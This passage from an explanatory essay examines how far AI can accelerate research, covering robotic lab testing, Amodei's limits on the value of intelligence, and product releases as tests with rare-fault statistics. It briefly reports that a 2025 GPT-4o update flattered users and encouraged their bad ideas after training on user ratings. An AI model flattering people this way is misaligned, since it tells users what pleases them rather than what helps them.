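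The robots' tests were also an imperfect guide to the final one. They used tiny wells in plastic trays, which let in less oxygen than the 2-millilitre tubes used in the hand tests. The $422 mixture made about 3 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.3 in the wells, the lowest of the six finalists. The mixture that did best in the wells came fifth in the tubes. Chance may explain part of this, since some measurements varied a lot, but a quick real test can evidently mislead in the same way as a simulation. The $698 figure also comes from another group's paper, not from a side-by-side test.

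Other laboratories have had success with materials. In 2025, Ju Li's group at MIT reported that its robotic system, CRESt, had explored more than 900 chemical combinations and run 3,500 electrical tests in three months. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The group described CRESt as an assistant to human researchers, not a replacement. That year, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University collected at least ten times as much data as before by measuring chemicals every half-second as they flowed through a reactor, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish.

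All these projects had a clear number to improve and a test that took a day or less, so they are good evidence about the many problems of this kind but weak evidence about diseases that develop over decades.

### Which fields have to wait?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei suggests a way to tell these problems apart. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each field, meaning how much extra intelligence would help if nothing else changed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field that lacks something else it needs gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that can limit this benefit: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of the system, people's permission and cooperation, and the laws of physics. The table applies his list to several fields.

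| Field | What mainly limits progress | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ideas and computing | Nearly everything |
| Particle physics | Data from colliders | Help to build the next collider sooner |
| Cell biology | Days or weeks per experiment, unclear data | Invent better measuring tools, need fewer rounds |
| Medicine | Years of follow-up, rules for trials | Choose better treatments to test, find early signs of success |
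| Chip-making | Factory time, physical laws | Improve each design more |
| Long-range weather forecasts | Chaos | Very little |

Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can find ways round them. For example, an AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on animals and takes days instead of months. He also thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, which scientists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

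Some of those years went on necessary experiments, which weakens the example. Scientists at Danisco, a food company, didn't show in the laboratory that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses until 2007. But Amodei's other evidence is stronger. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Biology as a whole could therefore advance ten times as fast even if a ten-year study of patients still took ten years, which makes his view compatible with Kelly's.

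### Releasing a product as a test

A company can also test an AI by releasing it. This can be very fast, and it can be the least expensive real test because customers pay to use the AI. Cursor, which makes an AI program for writing code, reported in September 2025 that its suggestion feature handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company released a new version, recorded which suggestions programmers accepted, trained the model on the results and released it again, all within about two hours. The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

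Reed expects most other work to be much slower. He guesses that without the internet's supply of code, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs still lack a comparable supply of data. AI companies would have to persuade customers to share records of their work, or take over one industry at a time and collect the data themselves. The need for these records gives their owners more power than they realise. Either approach would take years of negotiation or investment, and the AI's speed of thought would make little difference.

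Feedback from users can also be wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. The update had done well in automatic tests, and a small group of users had liked it, though a few expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI later explained that it had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably made the problem worse. Users sometimes gave high ratings to answers that pleased them but didn't help them. The full release revealed the fault within days, but by then a very large number of people had used the update.

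Rare faults are the hardest to find safely. If a fault harms a share p of users, the chance that n users all escape it is about e^(−pn). A company therefore needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a fault that harms one user in 100,000, that means 300,000 users, about three of whom would be harmed. A trial with 1,000 users would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

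If the harm appears immediately and the company stops the release at the first case, only about one person is harmed, however rare the fault is. But if a million new people start using the product every day and the harm takes 30 days to appear, a fault that harms one user in 100,000 will already have affected about 300 people by the time the first case appears. A company can limit this by releasing the product to a few thousand people and waiting, but then it loses the speed and scale that made release such a good test. Because simulated accidents hurt nobody, simulation is most valuable for faults like these, even when it is inaccurate.
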